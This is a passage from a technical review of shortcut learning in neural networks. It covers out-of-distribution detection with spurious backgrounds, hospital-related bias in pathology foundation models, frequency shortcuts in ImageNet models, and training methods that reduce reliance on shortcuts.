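Another surprising result is that the error rose more for house numbers than for empty scenes. One possible reason is that the threshold fell. If the network is less confident about birds on the wrong background, the threshold must be lower to accept 95% of familiar pictures, and a lower threshold lets in more unfamiliar pictures of every kind.

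The results for empty scenes varied by about 12 points between runs. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) also reports that regenerating Waterbirds with a different random seed could change detection results drastically. The trend is clearer in Ming and colleagues' test with digits on colored backgrounds, where the FPR95 for new digits on familiar colors rose from 5.4% to 13.5% to 30.5% at agreement rates equivalent to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

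### Confidence without an object

Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier that relies on the background can be confident about an input with no known object in it. Let b be the strength of the background along the direction the classifier uses, 2β the weight on it, and η the share of cows in the training data. If the input contains nothing that resembles either animal, the core features contribute nothing to the score, and the probability of "cow" is

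1 / (1 + exp(−2βb − ln(η/(1 − η)))).

With equal numbers of cows and camels and 2β = 2.94, the classifier gives an empty pasture a probability of 95% when b = 1 and 99.7% when b = 2. A strong enough background can produce any confidence below 100%. A classifier that used only the core features would give 50%, which a detector could easily flag. The theorem proves only that such inputs exist, and the evidence on whether they are common comes from the empty water scenes.

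The theorem also applies to some classifiers that pass Arjovsky and colleagues' test, which requires the same output layer to be optimal in every training environment. If there are no more environments than background dimensions, and the average backgrounds are linearly independent, some combination of background features predicts the label equally well in every environment.

Five training methods meant to reduce reliance on the environment gave an FPR95 between 70.8% and 73.8% on Waterbirds at p = 0.7, compared with 74.2% for ordinary training. Zhang and Ranganath offer a simpler explanation for some of these failures. The environments were the backgrounds themselves, so doing well on water scenes did not constrain what the network did with land scenes.

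### How distance can hide a missing animal

In Ming and colleagues' Waterbirds tests at p = 0.7, switching from the highest class probability to Mahalanobis distance reduced the FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% on unshared backgrounds, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% on shared ones. The representation thus contained a lot of information about unfamiliar inputs that the output didn't reflect, but this information helped much less when the background was familiar.

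A representation with two coordinates shows how this can happen. The core coordinate averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The nuisance coordinate averages +10 for grass and −10 for sand, with a standard deviation of 3. If p = 0.95, the average cow is at (1, 9) and the average camel at (−1, −9).

An empty pasture at (0, 10) is 1.4 units from the average cow in ordinary distance. A real cow on sand at (1, −10) is 2.2 units from the nearest class average, the camel's, so the empty pasture seems more familiar than the cow. Because landscapes vary so much, a detector has to accept distances up to about 6.2 to keep 95% of the familiar pictures. It then also accepts about 95% of empty pastures, so it does no better than chance. The missing animal changes the core coordinate by five standard deviations, but this has almost no effect on the distance because landscape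 dominates it.

Mahalanobis distance solves the problem in this example because it divides each coordinate by its spread. The empty pasture is then about 5 units away, while 95% of familiar pictures are within about 3. But most of the familiar pictures the detector rejects are cows on sand and camels on grass. A detector can have a very low FPR95 and still reject nearly all of these minority pictures.

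### Breaking the link between background and label

Zhang and Ranganath trace the failure to two causes: the output depends on the background, and the representation contains background information that makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike. They address the first cause by weighting each training example by p(y)/p(y | z), where z is the nuisance feature. In the running example, each majority picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 and each minority picture gets 0.5/0.05 = 10. The 950 majority pictures then have a total weight of 500, as do the 50 minority pictures, so the background no longer predicts the animal.

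On Waterbirds at p = 0.7, reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score on shared backgrounds from 82.1% to 86.9%. Reweighting requires knowing the nuisance feature, but using the outer border of each image instead of a background label worked about as well.

For distance-based detectors, they added a penalty on the information that the representation and label together give about the background. This generally improved detection on shared backgrounds, though not on colored digits and not reliably on CelebA at p = 0.9. However, it lowered balanced accuracy on Waterbirds at p = 0.7, from 93.1% with ordinary training to 88.8%.

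Zhang and Ranganath measured how well the background could be decoded from the representation, again as an AUROC. At p = 0.7, the AUROC was 92.1% after ordinary training, 92.3% after reweighting and 74.0% with the penalty added. Reweighting therefore improved detection from the output without making the background harder to decode.

### Where detection stands

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) improves the class averages instead of the network. The method starts with one average representation, or *prototype*, per class. It classifies the training examples by the nearest prototype and gives the misclassified ones prototypes of their own. It then reassigns each example to the nearest prototype of its class and recomputes the averages. In the running example, cows on sand would ideally get a separate prototype,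 so they would no longer pull the average for cows on grass toward sand. An input's score is its distance to the nearest prototype.

They tested this on five datasets where unfamiliar inputs share a shortcut with the training data, using a frozen 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. The FPR95 was:

| Dataset | Shared feature | Highest probability | Nearest neighbors | Refined prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
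| Waterbirds | Background | 87.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| UrbanCars | Background and nearby object | 97.3% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| Spurious ImageNet | Various, such as bird feeders | 74.1% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | Background | 83.8% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| CelebA | Gender | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Average | | 88.4% | 58.4% | 49.1% |

Detection is nearly perfect on Waterbirds, but a simple comparison with the nearest training examples does just as well, so the refinement contributes little. Much of the success probably comes from what the network learned about birds in pretraining. On the more realistic animal photographs, the best method still accepts 70% of unfamiliar animals. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the unfamiliar inputs are bald men, the method is barely better than chance. When the unfamiliar inputs shared no shortcut, the same method had an FPR95 of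 0.0% on all five datasets.

Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for methods that use the representation. Training may have strengthened the response to backgrounds, or it may have discarded bird features that didn't help to separate the two classes. The detection results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Some recent methods examine parts of a picture separately. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list the visible parts of each class, such as a bird's head and wings. They locate each part, blur everything around it and use CLIP to compare it with its description. A second score checks whether the parts are arranged normally. Compared with a standard whole-picture CLIP detector, the method reduced the FPR95 from 37.6% to 18.6% on ImageNet and from 73.0% to 22.7%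 on a task with closely related bird species. A version that used existing part labels for the birds reduced it to 18.7% with a single part. The pictures evidently contained details that distinguish the species, but those details had little influence on the whole-picture score. The benchmarks don't control how well the background predicts the label, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from removing a shortcut.

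*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) classifies several regions of a picture and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in training. This reduced the network's confidence from 52.9% to 20.8% on a picture of a dog and a shark in the ocean, where only the dog belonged to a known class. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes the size of the network's response to background regions during training, which reduces its overconfidence on unfamiliar pictures.

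### Correlation and the number of directions

Most of these studies vary how well the shortcut predicts the label, or which detector they use. They don't vary the number of nuisance directions, so worse detection at a higher p is not evidence that the nuisance feature space has grown. Zhang and Ranganath's decodability results suggest little change in how clearly the network represents the background. On Waterbirds, the background's decodability was 92.1% at p = 0.7 and 93.5% at p = 0.9. But the network was pretrained, and decodability doesn't determine the number of directions.

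There is good reason to think that the number of directions matters for detection. Zhang and Ranganath argue that extra nuisance dimensions make a distance detector more vulnerable to errors in its estimate of what familiar inputs look like. It can also fail without any such errors. Suppose a representation has one core coordinate, as in the cow example, and k independent, normally distributed nuisance coordinates that are unrelated to the label. After rescaling, the missing animal adds 25 to the squared distance of an empty pasture. The nuisance coordinates add about k, with a random variation of about √(2k), to the squared distance of every picture:

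| Nuisance coordinates k | Empty pastures accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 500 | 82% |

So if shortcuts did add many nuisance directions, they could make unfamiliar objects much harder to detect, even for a detector that rescales every direction correctly.

The closest experiment to a direct test is in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions using images without ink marks, then tested whether detectors flagged images with ink. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. They attribute this to color differences lying along directions in which the representation already varies a lot, so the detector gives them little weight. The same rescaling that helps detect a missing cow can therefore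 make an unusual color harder to detect.

Anthony and colleagues call these directions a "nuisance subspace". When they removed it from the representation before computing the scores, the gap between ink colors shrank for several detectors. This changed the detector's input but left the network's learned features intact. Because the training pictures contained no ink, the network can't have learned these directions by using ink as a shortcut, though it may have learned them from the colors of the lesions.

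## Studies of large pretrained models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a shortcut in the data or selected examples so that one would appear. They did neither for the large networks that pathologists are starting to use. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and companies and universities have trained these networks, called *pathology foundation models*, on millions of digital images of such slices. The models turn a small patch of an image into a representation, and developers train a simple classifier on it for a task such as detecting tumors. The images also carry marks of the hospital they came from. Because the records list both the tissue and the hospital, researchers can measure how strongly a model responds to each.

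### How a slide shows its hospital

A technician cuts the tissue into thin sections and stains them, usually with two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. Laboratories use different stains and procedures, and each make of scanner reproduces the colors a little differently. The differences are often visible. In Camelyon, a collection of lymph node images from breast cancer patients, patches from one Dutch hospital are clearly more purple than those from another.

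The hospital's marks don't determine whether a patch contains a tumor, so they are a nuisance feature. They become a shortcut when one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, because a classifier can then use the shade of purple to predict the diagnosis.

### The robustness index

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced a *robustness index* to compare how strongly a model's representations reflect cancer type and hospital. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations and counted how many showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same hospital. They then summed each count over all patches and divided the cancer-type total by the hospital total.

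Kömen and colleagues changed the formula for PathoROB, a larger public benchmark that they published in June 2026. The new index ignores neighbors that match the patch in both respects or in neither, since it is unclear whether tissue or hospital made them similar. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the formula as

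robustness index = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbors with the same tissue class from other hospitals, and OS is the number with another tissue class from the same hospital.

Suppose a tumor patch from hospital A has ten neighbors, and two models choose them differently:

| | Tumor, A | Tumor, B | Normal, A | Normal, B | 2025 index | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
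| Model 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8/6 = 1.33 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The two indices use different scales. The older index, from 2025, starts at 0 and has no upper limit, and a score of 1 means that tissue and hospital have equal weight. The PathoROB index runs from 0 to 1, and equal weight is at 0.5. A score of 0.8 therefore means that tissue clearly outweighs hospital on the PathoROB index, but that hospital outweighs tissue on the older one.

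The threshold for a good score also depends on the dataset. A model that produced random representations would score about 1 on the 2025 dataset, where a random pair of patches is as likely to share a cancer type as a hospital. On PathoROB it would score about 0.5 if there were as many tissue classes as hospitals. But one PathoROB dataset has six classes of esophageal tissue and only three hospitals, so the same model would score about 0.29 there.

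### The balance in current models

De Jong and colleagues tested ten public models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five hospitals. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. A linear classifier identified the hospital from the representations with 93–99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69–83%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a small patch of tissue doesn't always contain enough information to identify its organ.

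PathoROB covers 20 models, about 100,000 patches, 28 tissue classes and 34 hospitals. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of PathoROB's creators work, reports that the hospital could be identified with 88–98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that robustness scores in an earlier version of the study ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

The scores behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Grisi and colleagues, for example, found that Phikon-v2 scores 0.74 on esophageal tissue, 0.55 on a set of four cancer types and 0.02 on Camelyon. The Camelyon score means that almost all of the model's informative neighbors come from the same hospital and show the wrong tissue.

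Grisi and colleagues point out that the PathoROB index can rest on few images. On Camelyon, a patch's nearest neighbors mostly show the same tissue from the same hospital, so they don't count. Depending on the model, only 10–46% of the patches contributed to the score at all. Their alternative finds the five nearest neighbors of each informative kind, however far away they are, and compares the average distances:

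margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If a tumor patch is 0.3 away from the nearest tumor patches from other hospitals and 0.2 away from the nearest normal patches from its own hospital, its margin is −0.2, which means the hospital affects these distances more than the tissue type does.

On Camelyon, the median margins of 20 models ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 were positive. On the other two datasets, 19 models had positive medians in one case and all 20 did in the other. In most current models, tissue therefore outweighs the hospital for the typical patch. But for every model on every dataset, the average margin of the worst tenth of patches was negative.

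Nearly all the models encode both features clearly. On Camelyon, a vote among the nearest neighbors identified the tissue with 93–99% accuracy and the hospital with 91–100%. The models differ mainly in which feature is stronger. Models for which the vote identified the hospital more accurately tended to have lower median margins, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Part of this correlation is expected, because the vote and the margin both depend on distances between representations.

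### Model size and training data

Larger training sets seem to improve robustness. Ebbert and Della Corte cite PathoROB results in which the correlation between the amount of training data and robustness was 0.692. BIFOLD also reports that larger models trained on more varied data did best, as did models trained on images paired with text.

A correlation of 0.692 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and there are clear exceptions. Phikon-v2 trained on more than ten times as many patches as its predecessor, Phikon, but scored lower on the 2025 index (0.74 compared with 0.84). In the Camelyon results of Grisi and colleagues, CONCH, which has 86 million parameters and trained on about 21,000 slides, tied with Virchow2 for the highest median margin. Hibou-L came last, despite having 307 million parameters and training on more than a million slides. Midnight-12k trained on only 12,000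 slides and came first on the other two datasets, although one of them overlaps with its training data.

Virchow2, which was trained on twice as many slides as the original Virchow, did much better on the 2025 index. But its training also used random image changes adapted to pathology, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which models encoded the hospital and scanner more prominently than the biology, regardless of how much data they had trained on. This fits nine of the ten models in the 2025 study, but it is too strong as a general statement about current models because many of the newer margins are positive.

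### From hospital marks to wrong diagnoses

A model's strong response to the hospital does no harm if the classifier on top ignores it. To test whether classifiers do ignore it, De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbors, then checked which hospitals the neighbors behind each wrong answer came from. They used two cancer types for which they had patches from all five hospitals, so if the hospital played no role, about 20% of the misleading neighbors would come from the patch's own hospital. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was above 95% among the closest neighbors.

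A linear classifier was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the voting method got wrong because of their hospital, even though it has trained weights and could in principle learn to ignore the hospital. Some of this overlap may arise because those patches are difficult for any method.

BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

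Grisi and colleagues varied the strength of the shortcut by training linear classifiers on frozen representations, with the correlation between hospital and diagnosis ranging from none to complete. With two hospitals and two equally common diagnoses, their measure of correlation equals 2p − 1, so p = 0.95 corresponds to 0.9. They kept the size of the training set fixed and tested on balanced data. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets. On hospitals absent from training, the rank correlations were only 0.64 to 0.85, because a new hospital also brings differences unrelated to the planted shortcut.

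They repeated the test with four models that represent a whole slide at once, using prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Averaged over all levels of correlation, the classifiers lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy. The representations in these experiments were frozen, so the shortcut only made the classifiers rely more on directions the representations already contained. It could not have enlarged the nuisance feature space.

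Slides from a single hospital also differ from one another. Ebbert and Della Corte took nine prostate slides from nine patients at the same hospital and classified patches by cancer severity. Accuracy was 72–80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but only 47–60% when the test slide was new. HistoEncoder, the model whose representations best identified the source slide, also had the highest accuracy on new slides. Its training specifically on prostate tissue may have made it more sensitive to every kind of difference, relevant or not. Nine slides are too few to rank the models firmly, and slides are identifiable partly because of the patients' own biology.

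Other results are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumors, tested seven models in controlled staining and scanning experiments. Several were fairly robust, particularly when the classifier's training data included a few slides with different stains.

### Hospital marks without labels

Most pathology foundation models train without diagnoses, so a correlation between hospital and diagnosis can't be the main reason they respond to hospitals. (The students that copied CLIP in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues also trained without class labels and still did worse than CLIP on unfamiliar pictures.)

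Many of the models use DINOv2, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to different crops of the same image. Two crops of one patch share the hospital's stain and scanner, so color can help the network match them. These traces of the hospital may therefore act as a shortcut for the training task, even though they have no link to a diagnosis. Developers randomly alter the colors during training to make this cue less useful, but the measurements suggest that much of it remains.

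Some of the response doesn't require any training on pathology images. Grisi and colleagues included a control, DINOv2-B, that had trained on ordinary pictures. Among the pathology models, Hibou-B is the closest match, since it has the same number of parameters and uses the same general method, but trained on more than a million slides. These are the accuracies of a nearest-neighbor vote:

| Dataset | Tissue: DINOv2-B | Tissue: Hibou-B | Hospital: DINOv2-B | Hospital: Hibou-B |
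|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 91.9% | 97.3% | 91.2% | 99.9% |
| Four cancer types | 60.7% | 76.8% | 57.3% | 71.9% |
| Esophagus | 90.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 90.1% |

The control already identified the hospital well above chance (50% for Camelyon, 25% for the four cancer types and 33% for the esophagus). Training on slides seems to have made both the tissue and the hospital easier to identify. It also shifted the balance toward the hospital on Camelyon, where the median margin fell from 0.05 to −0.09, and on the esophagus data, where it fell from 0.18 to 0.13. The median margin rose slightly on the four cancer types.

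This is some of the best evidence from large models that a network's response to a nuisance feature can grow even when the feature offers no shortcut to the label. However, it compares two existing models, whose training may have differed in other ways, and it doesn't count directions.

### Fine-tuning against hospital differences

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten existing models further to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains, again without labels. Every model improved, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, but the original Phikon rose only from 0.48 to 0.63.

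Filiot and colleagues clustered Phikon-v2's representations of Camelyon images and measured how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the tissue, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. After fine-tuning, agreement with hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement with tissue rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. In the original model, the three hospitals that used the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, so much of the apparent response to the hospital is probably a response to the scanner.

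The models also performed slightly better. Their average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Filiot and colleagues infer that the directions related to scanners and stains are largely nuisance dimensions, and that removing them frees capacity for biology. That is plausible, but the models also received additional training. A comparison with models that were trained for the same additional amount, but not trained to ignore scanners, would show how much of the gain comes from removing these directions. Independent tests would also be useful, because the researchers work for the company that released two of the fine-tuned models.

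Their results offer a rare hint about how many directions the nuisance response spans. They used a dataset in which 7 scanners and 13 staining conditions produced 91 versions of the same tissue. For one stain, they plotted the representations of a model called H-Optimus-0 in two dimensions. Changing the scanner mostly shifted the whole cloud of points without changing its shape. If each scanner only added a fixed offset, the nuisance response would be strong, but the differences among the seven scanners would span at most six directions in the model's 1,536-dimensional representation.

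However, a two-dimensional plot can't rule out smaller effects in other directions, and Filiot and colleagues doubt that subtracting an offset would be enough. They tested how well each layer could match patches of the same tissue from different scanners. After fine-tuning, the network reached a given accuracy about eight layers earlier, so fine-tuning had changed earlier layers as well as the output.

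De Jong and colleagues had argued that removing the hospital's influence from a finished model without bias might be impossible, because the hospital directions are probably not perpendicular to the biological ones. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025), a correction lowered the AUROC for decoding the hospital in breast cancer images from 0.96 to 0.51, almost chance, while largely preserving disease classification. The hospital and biological information seem mostly separable, at least for that task.

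### Frequency shortcuts in ImageNet models

Networks trained on ordinary photographs can also use patterns that people don't easily notice. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for classes that a network can recognize from a small fraction of an image's frequencies. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they tried many random sets of frequencies and kept those that gave the network the lowest loss. They then searched within these sets at finer resolution until about 5% of the frequencies remained.

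They call a class a "shortcut class" if the network still recognizes more than a chosen share of its pictures from those frequencies alone. The number of such classes depends heavily on that threshold:

| Network | More than 10% recognized | More than 50% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B, a transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT, a transformer with convolutional layers | 781 | 142 | 3 |

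Very strong frequency shortcuts are therefore rare, but weaker ones are common. The larger ResNet had more of them than the smaller one. A better network may also recognize more from partial information, so the larger ResNet doesn't necessarily generalize worse.

These frequencies helped the networks on some tests and harmed them on others. The networks did better on shortcut classes than on other classes when the pictures contained noise, blur, fog or tiny changes designed to mislead them. These changes leave most textures intact. The networks did worse on shortcut classes when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys. This reversal is more informative than the advantage under noise, because the networks already did better on shortcut classes with ordinary test pictures.

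CCT had the most shortcut classes, but it was more accurate than ResNet-50 on damaged pictures (57.7% compared with 48.9%) and about as accurate on ordinary ones (80.6% compared with 80.1%). Wang and colleagues suggest that relying on certain frequencies can help if it doesn't stop the network from learning other features. The networks' different architectures could also explain the difference on damaged pictures.

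Some of these patterns may also not be shortcuts. At the 90% threshold, the only shortcut class for ResNet-18 was "window screen". The network recognized 94% of the filtered pictures but only 66% of the complete ones. A fine mesh is arguably what makes something a window screen, so its texture could be the core feature. The filter might also create a mesh-like pattern, which could lead the network to label filtered pictures of other objects "window screen" too.

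### Surface cues in language models

Shortcuts are easier to detect in some language tasks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, where a model judges how two sentences are related. In popular datasets for this task, models could predict the right answer from only one of the two sentences. The answer depends on both by definition, so these models must have used something else, such as negation words. Testing a model on one sentence can reveal a shortcut even if nobody knows which words the model used.

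The studies behind this example date from 2018, and later models may have different weaknesses. In the feature-strength experiments, the harmful-advice feature did better in a larger model, but one feature isn't enough to show that larger models rely less on surface cues.

Shortcuts are harder to identify in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. If human raters tend to prefer longer answers, length predicts the label and is far easier to extract than accuracy. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show that the reward model has made a mistake. Testing for a shortcut would require changing an answer's length while keeping its content equally good, which is difficult to do and to verify.

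### Missing comparisons

Lee and colleagues illustrate a more general problem with a hypothetical translation model. In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. When the model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, one neuron determines whether it uses the masculine form. That neuron could respond to the profession or to the gender, and researchers can't tell which from the training data. They need inputs that have one feature without the other, and they have to know which features to separate.

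The pathology studies have such inputs because the records include the hospital. The robustness index and the margin of Grisi and colleagues can't detect an unrecorded nuisance feature. Even "hospital" combines several things, including the scanner, the stain, tissue preparation and the patients themselves. De Jong and colleagues note that hospitals treat different groups of patients, so some differences between their slides may be medically relevant.

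To find out how many nuisance directions shortcuts add, researchers would have to train matched models on the same slides, with and without a correlation between hospital and diagnosis, and count the nuisance directions in each. The dataset with 91 versions of the same tissue provides this control for testing, but the models had already been trained on ordinary slides. The robustness index doesn't count nuisance directions either, because it depends only on which patches are nearest to one another.

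## Trials of changed training: what reduces shortcut reliance

If an explanation of shortcut reliance is right, removing the proposed cause should lead a network to use the core feature. Researchers have tried this by changing the loss, the data, the learning rate and the kind of model. A remedy that works is only partial evidence for the explanation behind it, because most remedies change several things at once.

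### Penalizing large output scores

Pezeshki and colleagues designed *spectral decoupling*, in *Gradient Starvation*, to stop one feature from reducing the gradient for another. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared output scores, so the loss becomes

Σ ln(1 + exp(−y_i s_i)) + (λ/2) Σ s_i².

With weight decay, the training equations link examples that share features. With the new penalty, those links cancel out in a very wide network, and each example has its own best margin m, which satisfies λm = 1/(1 + e^m). For λ = 0.01, m is about 3.36, which gives the correct label a probability of 97%.

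In the running example, a network can give every cow a score of 3.36 by using the animal alone. Any weight on the landscape would push cows on grass above this value and cows on sand below it, so the best landscape weight is zero. Without the penalty, some reliance on the landscape always lowers the loss. But a network could also reach equal margins by using the landscape and memorizing the 50 minority pictures, and the loss is the same for both solutions.

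The penalty doesn't remove the early slowdown either. Suppose a network has learned only the landscape, as well as the new loss allows. At p = 0.95 and λ = 0.01, its landscape score is 2.51 instead of 2.94, which leaves a larger cross-entropy gradient on the majority pictures. But the penalty also pulls those scores toward zero, and the two effects on the core gradient cancel exactly. That gradient is again 4p(1 − p) = 0.19 of its normal size, so any benefit must come later in training.

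On Colored MNIST, accuracy with reversed colors rose from 23.7% with ordinary training to 68.4% with the spectral decoupling penalty. A network trained on gray digits reached 73.0%. The method of Arjovsky and colleagues reached 67.1%, but it needs two training sets with different agreement rates, while spectral decoupling needs only one. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test environment, which they caution isn't possible in general. The penalty also lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. Predicting from color alone would give 85%, so anyone who tuned on ordinary held-out data would probably have rejected this setting.

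The penalized network had still learned color. On blank pictures with reversed colors, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. But the penalized network was less confident about these pictures, so the digit could outweigh the color when both were present.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, and average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This test used a variant that penalizes the distance between each score and a target value. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the target and the penalty's strength separately for blond and dark hair, so part of the gain may come from correcting for the rarity of blond hair. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that sampling the two hair colors equally alone raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9%.

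Puli and colleagues tested such penalties on Waterbirds, and Lim and colleagues tested them on colored digits. These trials showed smaller gains or no clear gain.

The penalty also made networks harder to mislead with tiny deliberate changes to the input. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on such inputs rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. This fits the idea that the network used more features, but a penalty on output scores can also weaken the gradients these attacks follow without making the network more robust.

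### Balancing the groups

Rebalancing reduces the correlation between the shortcut and the label. At p = 0.5, the shortcut no longer slows learning of the core feature, and the best contribution from the shortcut is zero. Researchers can reach this balance by discarding majority examples, repeating minority examples, or giving minority examples more weight. Group DRO instead shifts weight during training toward the groups with the highest loss.

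Fazla and Hashemi compared these approaches on Waterbirds, a version of Colored MNIST with p = 0.995, and two other sets of photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Its last column is their own method, which trains an ordinary network on a selected tenth of the data:

| Dataset | Balanced by class only | Balanced by group | Group DRO | Selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
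| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 75.7% | 74.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 74.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% |

Balancing by group helped on every dataset, though only slightly on MetaShift. This is expected if the correlation between the shortcut and the label is one cause of shortcut reliance. Balancing may not fully remove that reliance because giving minority examples more weight leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. Discarding majority examples can change that classifier because the network no longer has to fit them.

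The experiments support this only in part. On Waterbirds (92.7%) and UrbanCars-B (84.0%), networks trained on a random, group-balanced tenth of the data did better than networks trained on all the data with balanced groups. They did worse on MetaShift (70.1%) and Colored MNIST (71.7%), where the results varied widely between runs. One reason may be the number of minority examples available. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 pictures, enough to include all of the roughly 240 minority pictures and an equal number from the majority. In Colored MNIST, only 0.5% of the examples are in the minority, so they can make up at most 5% of a tenth.

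Balancing by group and Group DRO both require someone to record the shortcut for each training example. In *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that there is always some group whose omission from Group DRO either leaves an objective that ordinary training already satisfies or leaves one whose solution can serve the omitted group worse than ordinary training does. In their experiments on CivilComments, however, Group DRO with only one identity category known still raised worst-group accuracy over all the categories from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%.

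### Finding minority examples by their early errors

If the training data doesn't label the shortcut, a network's early mistakes may reveal it. *Just Train Twice* trains an ordinary network briefly, repeats the training examples it got wrong, and trains a second network on the result. *Learning from Failure* trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second one, and uses the first to decide which examples the second should focus on. Both methods assume that a network follows the shortcut early in training, so that it makes most of its mistakes on minority examples.

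They don't need group labels for training, but researchers have often used such labels to choose the settings. Gourabathina and colleagues' tables show how much this matters for the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tuned without group labels | Tuned with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% |
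| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 69.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 72.6% |

The last column contains earlier published figures and the others come from new runs, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. But Li and colleagues found something similar when they tuned on familiar data alone. Just Train Twice reached 42.1% on CelebA's worst group and Learning from Failure reached 34.0%, both below the 50.5% of ordinary training.

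These methods can also fail because their main assumption is wrong. Qiu and colleagues built two datasets in which the shortcut is nearly as complex as the core feature. One uses staircase functions with 10 entries for the shortcut and 14 for the core feature. The other uses dominoes in which the core half shows a cat or a dog and the shortcut half a car or a truck. These are the accuracies on balanced data:

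| Training | Staircases | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation in the training data | 88% | 85% |
| Ordinary training with the shortcut | 78% | 69% |
| Four earlier debiasing methods | 35–64% | 39–58% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

The debiasing methods did worse than no correction. In these datasets, a network learns part of the core feature alongside the shortcut, so many of its early mistakes are on difficult majority examples. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the suspected and actual minorities by dividing the number of examples in both by the number in either. The overlap never reached 0.5. The mistakes are also likely to be on examples where the partly learned core feature is misleading. Repeating these examples can teach the second network to use that feature in reverse, which may be why some accuracies fell below 50%.

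Fazla and Hashemi's method, published in June 2026, estimates the difficulty of the shortcut and of the core feature separately:

1. Train a biased network, and after each pass through the data give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss.
2. Freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithms of the first network's probabilities to the second network's scores.
3. Add up each example's loss over training, separately for the two networks.
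4. Select the examples that were hard for the biased network, fill the remaining places using the second network's losses, and train an ordinary network on the selection.

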